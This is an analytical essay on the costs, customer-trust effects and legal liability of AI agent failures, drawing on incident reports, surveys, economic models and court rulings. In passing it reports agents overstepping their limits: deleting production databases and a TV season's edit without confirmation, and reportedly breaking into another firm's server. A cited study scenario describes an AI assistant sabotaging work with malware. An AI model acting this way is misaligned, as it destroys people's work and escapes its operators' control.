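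The evidence that AI caused the March outages is weaker. Amazon says in its published correction that only one of the four incidents involved AI, and that an engineer in that incident followed bad advice an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon doesn't identify which incident this was, so the 6.3 million lost orders can't be reliably attributed to AI. A line deleted from a draft may have been cut because it was embarrassing or because it was wrong. If most engineers use AI every week, many outages will also have some connection to AI even though they would have happened without it. Amazon's systems can also fail badly without agents. A 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 disrupted Snapchat and Venmo, and the company blamed a bug in its automation software.

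The strongest evidence that Amazon moved faster than its controls is the briefing, which blamed new uses of generative AI for which best practices and safeguards were "not yet fully established", according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Dave Treadwell, the executive responsible for the retail site's infrastructure, also told staff that the company would add "controlled friction" when engineers changed the most important parts of the site.

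After the December outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production. In March, it began a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, according to NDTV, which cites Business Insider. Engineers had to get two reviews and document each change before deploying it. If these rules covered all code, Amazon could truthfully say it had no new approval rule specifically for AI, even though AI-assisted changes would face more review than before.

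In May 2026, Amazon shut down an internal leaderboard of AI use after finding that employees were using AI unnecessarily to climb it (The Indian Express, *Amazon discourages employees from ‘tokenmaxxing’ as AI usage drives up costs*). Some had reportedly raised their totals with MeshClaw, an internal agent that can deploy code. Rewarding engineers for running such an agent on unnecessary tasks adds risk as well as cost.

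On October 27, Amazon published revised guidelines for its software engineers. They describe AI adoption rates, token use and counts of code changes as "deeply flawed" measures when managers separate them from results, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*. Engineers who find that AI doesn't help with a task can now report this without it being treated as a failure. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) describes the change as a shift in emphasis from how much AI engineers use to what they achieve for customers. Amazon still expects AI to be central to software engineering, and it cites wasted money and needless complexity as its reasons for the revision, so the outages may have had little to do with it.

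Other companies reward AI use in the same way. In a 2026 survey by Atlassian, which sells software to development teams, six in ten developers said their employer treats AI use as a measure of productivity, and four in ten said they used it more than they needed to because they felt their employer expected it, according to ITPro's *‘Speeding up coding alone won’t translate into business outcomes’*.

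### How often software changes fail

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. These cases show how agents can fail, but not how often they do. According to RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a Russian news report on the study, Cyera searched 7,246 public incident reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and found 344 that concerned companies. It recorded actual damage in 137 cases, 65 of which involved deleted data. In almost every case, the agent had access to a command line or a code repository and didn't ask for confirmation before running a dangerous command.

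Cyera sells data-security products, including one for agents, so it benefits if companies worry about agent failures. The larger problem is that nobody knows how many agent tasks went well over the same period. If a million did, 137 damaging incidents would be a rate of about 1 in 7,300, and if a billion did, about 1 in 7 million. Companies also keep many failures private, and the press is more likely to report a deleted database than a slightly wrong invoice. The study is therefore more useful for finding common causes than for estimating risk.

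Failure rates can be calculated for software changes because the total number of changes is recorded. DORA, a Google research program on how organizations deliver software, uses the change failure rate, the share of changes to production that cause a failure someone has to fix. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025), a summary of the program's findings from that year, reports that AI helps teams deliver more software but often makes it less stable.

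The underlying report, Google's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), describes AI as an amplifier that helps well-run organizations and worsens the problems of badly run ones. The researchers surveyed nearly 5,000 professionals in June and July 2025, but almost all of them used AI, which left few non-users for comparison. The survey also doesn't show that AI writes worse code. Playtech notes that part of the instability comes from the larger number of changes, each of which could break something.

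*The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026), a post on a personal blog, discusses newer figures from DORA's 2026 report on the return from AI spending. Monthly incidents rose by nearly 60%, and incidents per pull request (a proposed change to shared code) rose by 242%. If both figures described the same teams' totals, the number of pull requests would have fallen by about half, yet the post also reports that teams with AI complete more coding tasks. The figures may come from different groups of teams or different ways of averaging, so the 242% is a poor guide to how much riskier a change has become.

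The same report models an increase in the change failure rate from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI. This figure is more plausible, and it includes a rough human baseline, because one change in 20 already failed before adoption. AI adds one failure per 100 changes, so if the average failure costs $10,000, the increase costs $100 per change. A developer whose time costs $80 an hour would have to save 75 minutes on each change to offset that, which seems achievable for many changes but not for a one-line correction.

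The number of changes can matter more than the failure rate. In the Czech interview *McLaren Stanley (Amazon): AI programátory nenahrazuje, ale mění jejich roli*, published by Computertrends, Amazon engineer McLaren Stanley discussed a 4.5-fold increase in his teams' production releases. If a company went from 100 releases a month to 450 and its failure rate rose from 5% to 6%, its failed releases would rise from 5 a month to 27.

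| | Releases | Failure rate | Failures per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| More releases, same failure rate | 450 | 5% | 22.5 |
| More releases, higher failure rate | 450 | 6% | 27 |

About four-fifths of the extra failures come from the larger number of releases. Even if AI wrote code as reliable as a person's, the company would have more than four times as many failures to handle. It may well accept this in exchange for 4.5 times as many releases, but its repair staff need to keep up. To keep total repair time constant in this example, the company would have to cut the time per failure by 81%. Stanley says his teams run full sets of automated tests every time someone saves code, and that agents find the cause of a crash much faster than people do.

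AI's share of failures can also be a misleading measure of its risk. The software-analytics company DX reports in *AI in engineering* that AI wrote more than half of merged code by the second quarter of 2026. A company with that mix should expect AI-written code in roughly half of its failures even if that code is no riskier than code written by people. A fair test would randomly assign similar changes to people and agents, put all the changes through the same checks, and compare how often each group's changes fail and how much damage they do.

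### The bill for one outage

Companies rarely publish what an outage cost them, but we can estimate the cost from its parts. Suppose the online shop receives 100 orders an hour and earns $15 on each, and an agent's faulty change takes down the checkout for six hours. The numbers are illustrative.

| Cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Downtime | 600 missed orders, half of them placed later; 300 × $15 | $4,500 |
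| Repair | 5 engineers × 10 hours × $80 | $4,000 |
| Refunds | Shipping fees on 400 late orders × $10 | $4,000 |
| Penalties | Payment to a business customer whose contract promised a working site | $5,000 |
| Rework | 60 hours of correcting orders by hand × $30 | $1,800 |
| **Total** | | **$19,300** |

The shop's managers would probably notice the missed orders first, but these make up less than a quarter of the outage's total cost. The shop gains $2.89 for each ticket its support agent handles, so the agent would have to handle about 6,700 tickets to cover that cost. The total excludes any legal claims and the loss of customers who never return.

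How many customers place their missed orders later depends on the product. Someone who wants a water bottle can try again in the evening, so Amazon's 6.3 million lost orders probably overstate its lost sales. A customer standing at a car-rental counter during PocketOS's outage couldn't wait 30 hours. Refunds can also be tiny compared with the damage. Getting back a month's subscription fee, for example, does little for a customer who has lost a year of records.

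Rebuilding lost work can be the largest cost of an agent failure. In October 2026, an agent with access to a production server reportedly erased the finished edit of a television season a few weeks before its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The edit had taken months. A firm in that position pays for the work twice and may also miss its release date.

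Companies also pay for rework on ordinary days. In Atlassian's survey, half of the developers said they spend at least four hours a week managing AI output, and two-thirds said they have to fix errors in it. At that rate, a company with 50 developers would spend at least 100 hours a week managing AI output. At $80 an hour, that is over $400,000 a year, which is more than the cost of 20 of the shop's outages.

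The hours spent "managing" aren't all losses, because they presumably include review that the company would want anyway. The figures are developers' own estimates, from a survey by a vendor that sells tools for organizing their work. Even so, a company that counts only its outages may overlook the larger cost of these hours, unless an outage is very expensive.

### A few failures carry most of the cost

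The change failure rate counts a ten-minute glitch and a 30-hour outage equally, even though failures vary widely in the damage they do. Amazon reportedly lost more than 50 times as many orders in its March 5 outage as in the incident three days earlier, so the average of 3.2 million lost orders is far from both figures. The December outage lasted longer than either but, by Amazon's account, prompted no customer inquiries.

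Suppose an agent causes 1,000 failures with the following costs:

| Number of failures | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | $100 | $90,000 |
| 90 | $2,000 | $180,000 |
| 9 | $20,000 | $180,000 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The average failure costs $1,450, but nine out of ten cost only $100, and the single worst one accounts for 69% of the total. A short history may not include the worst failure, as in the earlier example of customer records sent to a stranger. After 100 failures, a firm has a 90% chance of not having seen it, and the average in its records would then typically be about $450, less than a third of the true figure. If the worst failure still didn't happen, the firm might also give the agent broader permissions, which would make that failure worse when it did.

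Pooling data from many firms would help, because a failure that one firm sees once in ten years happens somewhere every month. But an average across firms can mislead a particular firm. PocketOS could lose its database only because its agent held a key that allowed it to delete the database. A company that uses the same model but has keys with narrower permissions and separate backups doesn't face the same risk.

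The uneven costs also affect which improvements are worth paying for. If a better model prevented half of the $100 failures in the example, the firm would save $45,000, or 3% of its losses. If the firm instead limited the agent's access so that no failure could cost more than $20,000, it would save $980,000, or 68%, even though the agent made as many mistakes as before.

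## How failures cost a firm its customers' confidence

The $19,300 bill for the shop's outage did not include lost business from customers who never came back. A customer leaves over a failure only after noticing it, blaming the company, expecting it to happen again and deciding that leaving is worth the trouble. The table shows how many of 100,000 support contacts reach each of these steps, using illustrative shares.

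| Step | Share of the previous row | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets the contact wrong | 3% | 3,000 |
| The customer notices | 50% | 1,500 |
| The customer blames the company | 80% | 1,200 |
| The customer expects more failures | 50% | 600 |
| The customer leaves | 20% | 120 |

Overall, 4% of the customers whose contact fails end up leaving. If each would have brought in another $400 of profit, the company loses $48,000, or $0.48 per contact. The agent saves $5.20 in labor on each contact, so the lost profit offsets only about 9% of the saving. It would offset all of the saving if 43% of those customers left. If employees handled the contacts instead and got 1% of them wrong, 40 customers would still leave.

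A failure that reaches the news can drive away customers the agent never served. Suppose the company has a million customers and 0.5% of them leave after such a story. It loses 5,000 customers, worth $2 million. The agent saves $4.72 per contact after ordinary customer losses, so the company needs about 424,000 contacts to recover the $2 million, or a little over four months at 100,000 contacts a month.

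Even so, the agent would save about $5.7 million a year, before the cost of checks and repairs. It would take nearly three such stories a year to cancel those savings. A company can therefore lose a lot of its customers' confidence and still save money by automating.

### Whether people forgive machines

There is some evidence that people forgive a company more easily for an algorithm's error than for an employee's. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, asked 403 adults to rate a fictional investment company. Some had read that an algorithm had lost customers' money, some that a manager had, and others had read a description of the company that mentioned no error.

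| Who did the work | Rating without an error | Rating after an error | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 5.55 | 4.55 | 1.00 |
| Employees | 5.31 | 3.63 | 1.68 |

The two ratings after an error differ by about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect. In another experiment, 157 people could donate part of their pay to charity through a retailer that had run an offensive advertisement. They gave an average of 21 cents if an algorithm had designed the advertisement and 8 cents if managers had. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi explain that people hold an algorithm less responsible because they think it is less able to form intentions.

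But this leniency disappeared for systems that resemble today's agents. When the researchers named the investment algorithm Charles, the company's rating after the error was 3.74, almost as low as for a human manager. In an experiment about offensive posts on Twitter, participants rated the company 4.76 when an ordinary algorithm had chosen the posts, but 4.21 when the algorithm used machine learning and 4.20 when employees had chosen them. Many support agents have human names and all run on machine learning, so a company probably can't count on much leniency when they fail.

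A customer might not blame a shop much for its AI agent's mistake but still distrust the agent and ask for an employee next time. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) describes earlier experiments in which people watched an adviser make mistakes. They then reduced their reliance on an algorithm more than on a person, unless the algorithm could learn.

Customers may also read too much into an AI's mistakes on tasks that people find easy. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the abstract of a study in which people assumed that AI finds the same tasks difficult as humans do, and drew overly strong conclusions when it failed at something easy for a person. An agent that handles a complicated exchange correctly but misreads a date could lose more of a customer's confidence than its overall failure rate justifies.

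If an employee works with the AI, the employee may get the blame. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 participants judged human experts who had AI support. When the expert failed, trust in the expert fell significantly, but trust in the AI did not fall significantly. The study didn't test whether the two effects differed, so it only suggests that a reviewer who approves an agent's wrong refund might look worse than the agent.

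### One company's failure and another company's agent

Longoni and colleagues also ran 13 experiments, with 3,724 participants in total, to test whether one AI failure makes people expect failures from other systems. In one, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose state-funded home care fell from 56 to 32 hours a week. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, in Kentucky was to make similar mistakes.

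On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.32 for the other algorithm and 4.84 for the other person, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. In most of the other experiments, the difference was between 0.3 and 0.65 standard deviations. Participants who worked or had trained in technology showed about the same effect as everyone else. Longoni and colleagues attribute the effect to a belief that algorithms are more alike than people are.

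Most of the experiments lacked a control group that read about no failure, so they don't show how much reading about a failure lowered trust in the second system. Some participants may already have expected algorithms to make more mistakes. Two results make it less likely that this expectation explains the whole gap. The gap remained when the researchers told everyone that 35% to 40% of such calculations were wrong, but disappeared when they added that each state used a different contractor and that the algorithms had little in common.

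In the experiment closest to the situation of competing firms, 299 participants read about a mistake by an algorithm, a person or a brand, then rated how likely another of the same kind was to fail. The average rating was 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. Blaming "the AI" in a news story may therefore harm competitors more than blaming the company.

In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) found a less consistent difference between AI and people. Participants read about an office assistant that deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for late work, then rated from 1 to 7 how likely a whole group was to act immorally.

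| Group rated | After neutral behavior | After the sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (first experiment) | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants (first experiment) | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| All AIs (second experiment) | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| All humans (second experiment) | 4.05 | 4.15 |

In the first experiment, which had 720 participants, the sabotage damaged both groups' reputations, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. In the second, which had 684, it damaged the reputation of AIs in general but not of humans in general. The first comparison seems more relevant to business, because a customer who gets bad service from one call center compares it with other call centers rather than with humans in general. Sabotage is also much worse than a wrong refund.

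Distrust of one automated system can spread to others even when the failure involves no moral offense. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes an earlier finding, the "one bad apple" effect, in which people who had used one poor prediction system became less willing to use unrelated ones. In a retail example from Longoni and colleagues, Best Buy hired a company whose algorithm wrongly barred many shoppers from returning products, and the resulting lawsuit also named other companies that had automated their refund policies.

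### Confidence as a shared resource

If one company's failure makes customers wary of every company's agents, confidence in AI service is partly a shared resource. A company that damages it bears only some of the harm.

Suppose ten companies each use AI agents to handle 1.2 million customer contacts a year. One has a publicised failure, and for the next year 10% of its contacts go to employees because customers refuse to deal with the agent. At each of the other nine, 2% of contacts go to employees for the same reason. Each of these contacts costs an extra $5.20.

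The failure costs the first company $624,000 and the other nine a total of about $1.12 million. A safeguard that lowers the yearly chance of this failure by ten percentage points is worth about $62,000 a year to the first company but about $175,000 to all ten together. If the safeguard costs $100,000 a year, the first company won't buy it, although the group would gain if it did.

Lost customers can reverse this result. If the company also expects to lose 5,000 customers, worth $2 million in total, the safeguard is worth about $262,000 a year to it, and it will buy the safeguard in its own interest. Its competitors may even profit from the failure, since they would lose only $1.12 million and could gain up to $2 million from customers who switch. Companies therefore have too little reason to protect the shared resource mainly when customers can't easily leave, or when customers remember that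 "an AI" failed but not which company's it was.

Telling customers that a person makes the final decision may limit the spillover. In another of Longoni and colleagues' experiments, participants who had read about one algorithm's failure rated the chance of another failure at 5.39 if the second algorithm worked alone, but 4.30 if it only assisted a person. The participants only read that a person would decide, so a company might win the same confidence by advertising a reviewer who approves everything without reading it.

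### Companies that brought people back

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known example of a firm that changed its mind. According to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, its AI assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two-thirds of the company's customer chats. Finextra reports that chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said the assistant did the work of 700 employees. Klarna's workforce had shrunk from 5,000 to 3,800 as people left, and he hoped to reduce it to 2,000.

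In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost, which had lowered quality, as Fortune (2025) reports. The company began testing a group of remote employees to answer customers' questions, and he promised that customers could always reach a person.

This reversal was smaller than it sounds. Klarna had never stopped using human agents, and the plan was largely to replace some of them with other people. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* notes that Klarna hoped the remote employees would eventually replace the few thousand human agents whose work it outsourced. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company still wasn't replacing most employees who left. By early 2026, according to Sacra, the assistant did the work of more than 850 agents. It still answered the easy questions, while people handled harder ones and a "VIP" service.

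Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its job cuts sooner. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, according to Information Age. The bank had expected the bot to reduce calls by 2,000 a week, but The Market Online reports that calls increased. The Finance Sector Union, which represents the bank's employees, says in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* that the bank offered overtime and had team leaders answer phones.

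The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. The bank then apologized and reversed the job cuts, but not its use of the voice bot. It told HRD that its assessment had not considered everything it should have (*CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*), and it let the affected employees choose between staying and voluntary redundancy.

This case is better evidence of poor planning than of lost confidence. Calls may have risen because customers the bot failed to help rang again, or for some unrelated reason. Even the expected drop was only about nine calls per working day for each of the 45 employees, which by itself would hardly justify cutting all their jobs.

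Such reversals may be common. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* describes a survey of 2,000 US hiring managers by the staffing firm Robert Half. In the survey, 32% said their organization had cut a role mainly because of AI or automation and later rehired for it. Among those who had rehired, 40% cited knowledge that AI couldn't replace, 38% cited a greater need for human oversight than expected, and 35% cited disappointing productivity gains. Robert Half has an interest in such findings, and these reasons concern the work itself more than customers leaving.

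In a survey of over 2,500 business leaders for Sinch, which sells customer-communication software, 74% said they had shut down or rolled back an AI customer-service agent. ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service* reports that the most common reason was exposure of customers' data, at 31%, followed by false statements or risks to the brand, at 22%. Among companies that considered their safeguards mature, 81% had shut down or rolled back an agent. Sinch suggests that these companies notice failures sooner, which is plausible, though they may also have deployed more agents. Of all respondents, 98% were still increasing their spending on AI.

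### Whether customers actually leave

Many customers tell pollsters that they dislike AI service, but this is weak evidence that they will leave. Tangermann (2026), in *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI*, reports a survey of 1,001 US adults by Parloa, a company that sells AI agents for customer service. More than half said they try to get around chatbots. The survey asked about attitudes and habits, so it doesn't support the headline's claim that customers are leaving.

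But 85% of the same people said they would be likely to embrace an automated system that resolved nine out of ten problems. About 26% said their biggest frustration was a bot that didn't understand them, while nearly 23% chose long hold times. Someone who wants a refund at midnight may well prefer an AI agent that answers immediately to waiting until morning for an employee.

Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, combined 943 results from 327 studies of robots, chatbots and algorithms. Customers often said they were sceptical of automated service, but they chose it and bought from it about as readily as they did with people. The studies date from 2000 to 2023, so most of the systems were less capable than today's. The finding is also about customers in general, and those an agent has just failed may behave differently.

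Businesses' own reports come closer to showing whether customers actually switch. IT Brew reports that in a survey of more than 400 IT leaders by Kore.ai, a company that sells AI agents, 28% said they had lost customers because of agent failures. IT leaders may not know why customers left, and the figure doesn't show how many did. In a PYMNTS survey of small businesses, 23% said they had gained customers who specifically wanted a person to do the work, while 5.1% said they had lost sales to competitors that used AI. This suggests that some customers seek out human service. But the percentages count businesses, not sales, and a single lost contract could be worth more than several new customers.

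Even a company with complete records would find the effect hard to measure. It could randomly assign customers to an agent or an employee and compare how many left within a year. In the example above, if each customer made one contact, the agent would drive away 0.12% of customers and employees 0.04%. If 10% of customers leave every year for other reasons, the company would need over two million customers in each group to detect the difference reliably. A company could therefore lose customers because of its agent for years without seeing the loss in its sales figures.

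It would be much easier to follow the customers whose contacts failed. Their yearly departure rate would be 14% instead of 10%, and about 900 people in each group should be enough to detect the difference. This isn't a randomized comparison, though, and customers with difficult requests may already have been unhappy. The company would also have to keep checking which contacts failed.

### Selling a person, and customers who can't leave

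Some companies see an opportunity in other companies' automation. In the summer of 2026, the showerhead brand Sproos set up a phone line that its own employees answer, according to Modern Retail's *Customer-service phone lines are getting a second look thanks to AI fatigue*. The line gets about 30 calls a day. Co-founder Benjamin Fix says the company wants to stand out from "all those AI robots". The cookware company Made In has both a chatbot and a phone line, and its staff join video calls to help customers cook eggs.

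At $6.00 a call, 30 calls a day for six days a week would cost about $56,000 a year. A company would need to win or keep about 140 customers worth $400 each to cover that. This may be a good investment for a small brand with expensive products, but less so for a shop that competes mainly on price. Paying for these calls also sets a company apart less if every competitor does it.

Human service has less commercial value where customers can't easily leave. Someone with a mortgage or an open insurance claim may put up with a bad agent for months because switching companies would be more trouble. If 0.4% of customers leave after a failure instead of 4%, the company's loss falls from 48 cents per contact to about 5 cents. The company then has about a tenth of the financial incentive to prevent failures, even though they harm customers just as much.

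California will give such customers another option from January 1, 2027, when people there gain the right to speak to a human customer-service agent, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026), which quotes Ars Technica. A company must provide one within 15 minutes of the request or schedule the conversation within one business day. A company with a poor AI agent will have to pay for more conversations with employees, which gives it some reason to improve the AI agent even if no customers leave. But reaching a person doesn't by itself compensate a customer for any harm the AI agent has already done.

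## Who pays when an agent causes harm

Suppose each failure of the shop's support agent costs $90, of which the shop bears $30 and customers bear $60, for example by buying a replacement or paying a late fee. Economists call the customers' share an externality, a cost of a firm's decision that falls on others. As before, the agent saves $5.20 per ticket and gets 3% of tickets wrong, and a $1.50 review catches 70% of the failures.

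| Per ticket | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Shop's gain | $4.30 | $3.43 |
| Customers' expected loss | −$1.80 | −$0.54 |
| Total | $2.50 | $2.89 |

Skipping review earns the shop 87 cents more per ticket but costs its customers another $1.26, a combined loss of 39 cents. A shop that considers only its own profit will therefore skip review. Review is worth the cost to the shop only if the shop bears at least $71.43 of each $90 loss.

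### How a firm's share of the loss sets its spending

A firm can also review some tickets and not others. Catalini and colleagues work out how much a profit-maximizing firm would spend on checking. It chooses the budget *B* that minimizes

*C(B) + ℓ × (1 − τ) × (1 − s(B)) × L*

*C(B)* is the cost of checking with a budget of *B*, and *L* is the amount of work the agents do. The firm reliably checks a share *s(B)* of that work, and a share *1 − τ* of the rest goes against what people wanted. The firm loses *ℓ* for each unit of the resulting harm, through lawsuits, fines, insurance or damage to its reputation. It raises *B* until the last dollar of checking saves it one dollar of its own losses. If *ℓ* falls towards zero, so do those savings, and the budget falls to the lowest level possible.

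Suppose the shop spends *x* dollars per ticket on review, and a share *e*^(−0.8*x*) of the failures still gets through. At $1.50 per ticket, that share is about 30%, as before.

| Share of the $90 the shop bears | Review spending per ticket | Failures that get through | Review cost plus everyone's losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.96 | 46% | $2.21 |
| 67% | $0.46 | 69% | $2.33 |
| 50% | $0.10 | 93% | $2.60 |
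| 33% | $0.00 | 100% | $2.70 |

In this example, the shop stops reviewing altogether once its share of the harm falls below about 46%. A firm can therefore bear a large part of the harm it causes and still have no financial reason to check.

The formula also implies that a firm has more reason to check if it runs more agents. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to hire expert reviewers in fields such as health care and finance, where failures are expensive for the firm, and to do without them where the harm is spread thinly over many people. They add that checking also benefits other firms, because knowledge about failures and tools for finding them pass from one firm to another. Firms don't count that benefit, so even careful ones tend to check too little.

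### The model provider's part

The shop's agent runs on a model from another company, which could also have prevented some of the failures. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with support chatbots. The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms can add training of their own before they compete for customers. When the model makes a mistake, only the firm that deployed it pays. Its cost per unit of sales is

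*c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β*

Here *n* is the provider's safety training and *k* is the firm's own, both measured in data points. The exponent *ρ*, between 0 and 1, reflects how well the provider's general training carries over to the firm's task. Training can reduce the accident cost *b* but not *a*, and *β* measures how quickly *b* falls.

Each firm aims for the same total level of training:

*K = (βbA / λ)^(1/(1+β))*

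*λ* is the cost of a data point, and *A* is how much profit the firm loses when its unit cost rises. The provider's training counts towards *K*, and the firm supplies the rest. If *β* is 1 and a law triples the accident cost a firm bears, for example by raising the shop's share from $30 to $90, *K* rises by about 73%.

Competition affects this level in two ways. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to firms with moderately similar products and sets the level for two competing firms to 100.

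| Number of firms | Level each firm chooses | Level that maximizes the industry's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 |

Competing firms train more than they would if they coordinated, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. But as the number of firms grows, each one sells less and has fewer accidents to prevent, so it trains less. The provider's training helps every firm, so the provider's incentive to train grows with the number of firms. In a large enough market, the provider does all the training, and total training rises again.

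Competition looks better here than in the rush-or-wait game because safety training doesn't delay a firm's release. But competition helps only because accidents cost the firm money. If customers bore the whole loss, *b* would be zero and no firm would do safety training, however many rivals it had.

The provider tends to train too little because the firms keep part of the gain from its training. If it captures half of that gain in flat fees, *ρ* is 0.5, and the firms still do some training themselves, the provider collects only a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. The firms would pay for more if they acted together, but each negotiates alone.

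Splitting the existing liability differently between the two companies doesn't solve this. If a law made the provider pay the shop's $30 for each failure, the provider would expect to pay 90 cents per ticket and would raise its fee by 90 cents. Neither company would change its training. Making both companies pay for harm that customers now bear does increase training, unless the extra cost shrinks their business so much that they have less reason to invest. In the model, the share of the harm that the two companies bear together matters most.

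This result assumes that the provider and the firm negotiate the fee and the firm's safety spending together. In practice, a provider can't easily see whether a shop reviews its tickets, and a small shop can't inspect the provider's training. The division of liability then matters more, because each company has a reason to neglect whatever the other can't see. The model also leaves out catastrophic failures and assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly.

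### What the contracts do

Many shops accept a vendor's terms without negotiating. Meta's new commercial terms took effect on October 30, 2026, and a business accepts them by continuing to use Meta's products. According to National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*, the terms make business customers entirely responsible for AI errors. Under30CEO's *AI Liability*, which relies on other outlets' reports, adds that customers must cover Meta's legal costs if someone sues over one of Meta's business agents. These terms are close to Tsoy's starting assumption that only the deploying firm pays.

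Providers can also require controls by contract. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which took effect on November 12, sets extra requirements for high-risk uses and guidelines for customer-facing agents. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the policy requires human oversight of decisions that strongly affect people's rights or wellbeing. Anthropic can limit or end a customer's access for violating the policy. For a shop that gains $2.89 on each of 20,000 tickets a month, losing the agent would cost about $58,000 a month, which is probably more than most customers' claims.

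A contract between a provider and a shop settles which company reimburses the other, but it doesn't bind the shop's customers, who can still sue.

### What courts have decided

In Moffatt v. Air Canada, a Canadian small-claims tribunal ruled in 2024 that the airline was responsible for incorrect information its chatbot gave a customer. After Mr. Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page on the airline's website contradicted this, and Air Canada refused the refund.

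The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own statements, an argument the tribunal called "remarkable". The tribunal found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its information accurate and awarded Moffatt C$650.88, as Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha explain in *AI chatbots and corporate liability*. The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) predicts that English courts will reason in much the same way.

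A German court has since rejected another common defence, that users know AI makes mistakes and can check for themselves. Google made this argument, but on June 9, 2026, the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for AI search summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams (Heaton, 2026, *You can't blame the AI*). The court treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business activities (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). The ruling makes economic sense because a company can correct an error once, while thousands of users would each have to discover it. Because the court is regional, higher courts could still disagree.

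The outcome of Moffatt depended on whether the company had taken reasonable care, the usual test in negligence cases. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm no matter how careful it was. The table shows how each rule changes the shop's gain per ticket if every injured customer claims and the court counts review as part of reasonable care.

| Rule | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
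| No liability (the shop bears $30) | $4.30 | $3.43 |
| Negligence | $2.50 | $3.43 |
| Strict liability | $2.50 | $2.89 |

Both rules make review worthwhile. The reward is larger under negligence, because a careful shop doesn't have to pay for its customers' losses. But the customers then bear those losses, so the shop may automate work that does more harm than good overall.

Negligence also depends on the court choosing a sensible standard of care. According to Legal 500, courts haven't settled questions such as how much oversight is reasonable and how often a company should test its chatbot. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told a US Senate hearing on September 30 that in many cases agents work too fast and in too great a volume for detailed human supervision (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Requiring a person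 to approve every action would in effect ban many agents, so checking a sample of actions and tightly limiting what agents are permitted to do seem a more workable standard.

US courts can already apply several older laws when AI agents cause harm, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). An influential summary of American agency law treats a computer program as its user's instrument, so a firm can't easily disown what its program did. Nearly every state recognizes contracts that software makes without human review, so an agent that places an order probably binds the firm using it. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against an AI chatbot company proceed.

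Hacking laws are harder to apply because they generally require someone to have acted intentionally or knowingly, and a company may not know that its agent broke into another firm's server to finish a task. Two lawsuits against OpenAI, one from a nonprofit and one from Florida's attorney general, may show how far existing laws apply.

### European product law and bank supervision

European Union member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the revised Product Liability Directive into national law, and it applies to products that companies place on the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person can claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence, but has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage. If technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it. The manufacturer can't use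 a contract to escape its liability to the injured person.

The directive covers injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, and companies can't claim under it. If a defective agent erased someone's family photos, that person might have a claim, but PocketOS would not have had one for its database, and neither would a customer who missed a refund. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025. National contract and negligence law therefore still governs most mistakes by a support agent.

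Banks also answer to supervisors, who can act before any customer sues. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 17, 2025, a financial firm that relies on an outside technology supplier remains fully responsible for meeting its own obligations. A bank can still get the supplier to reimburse it.

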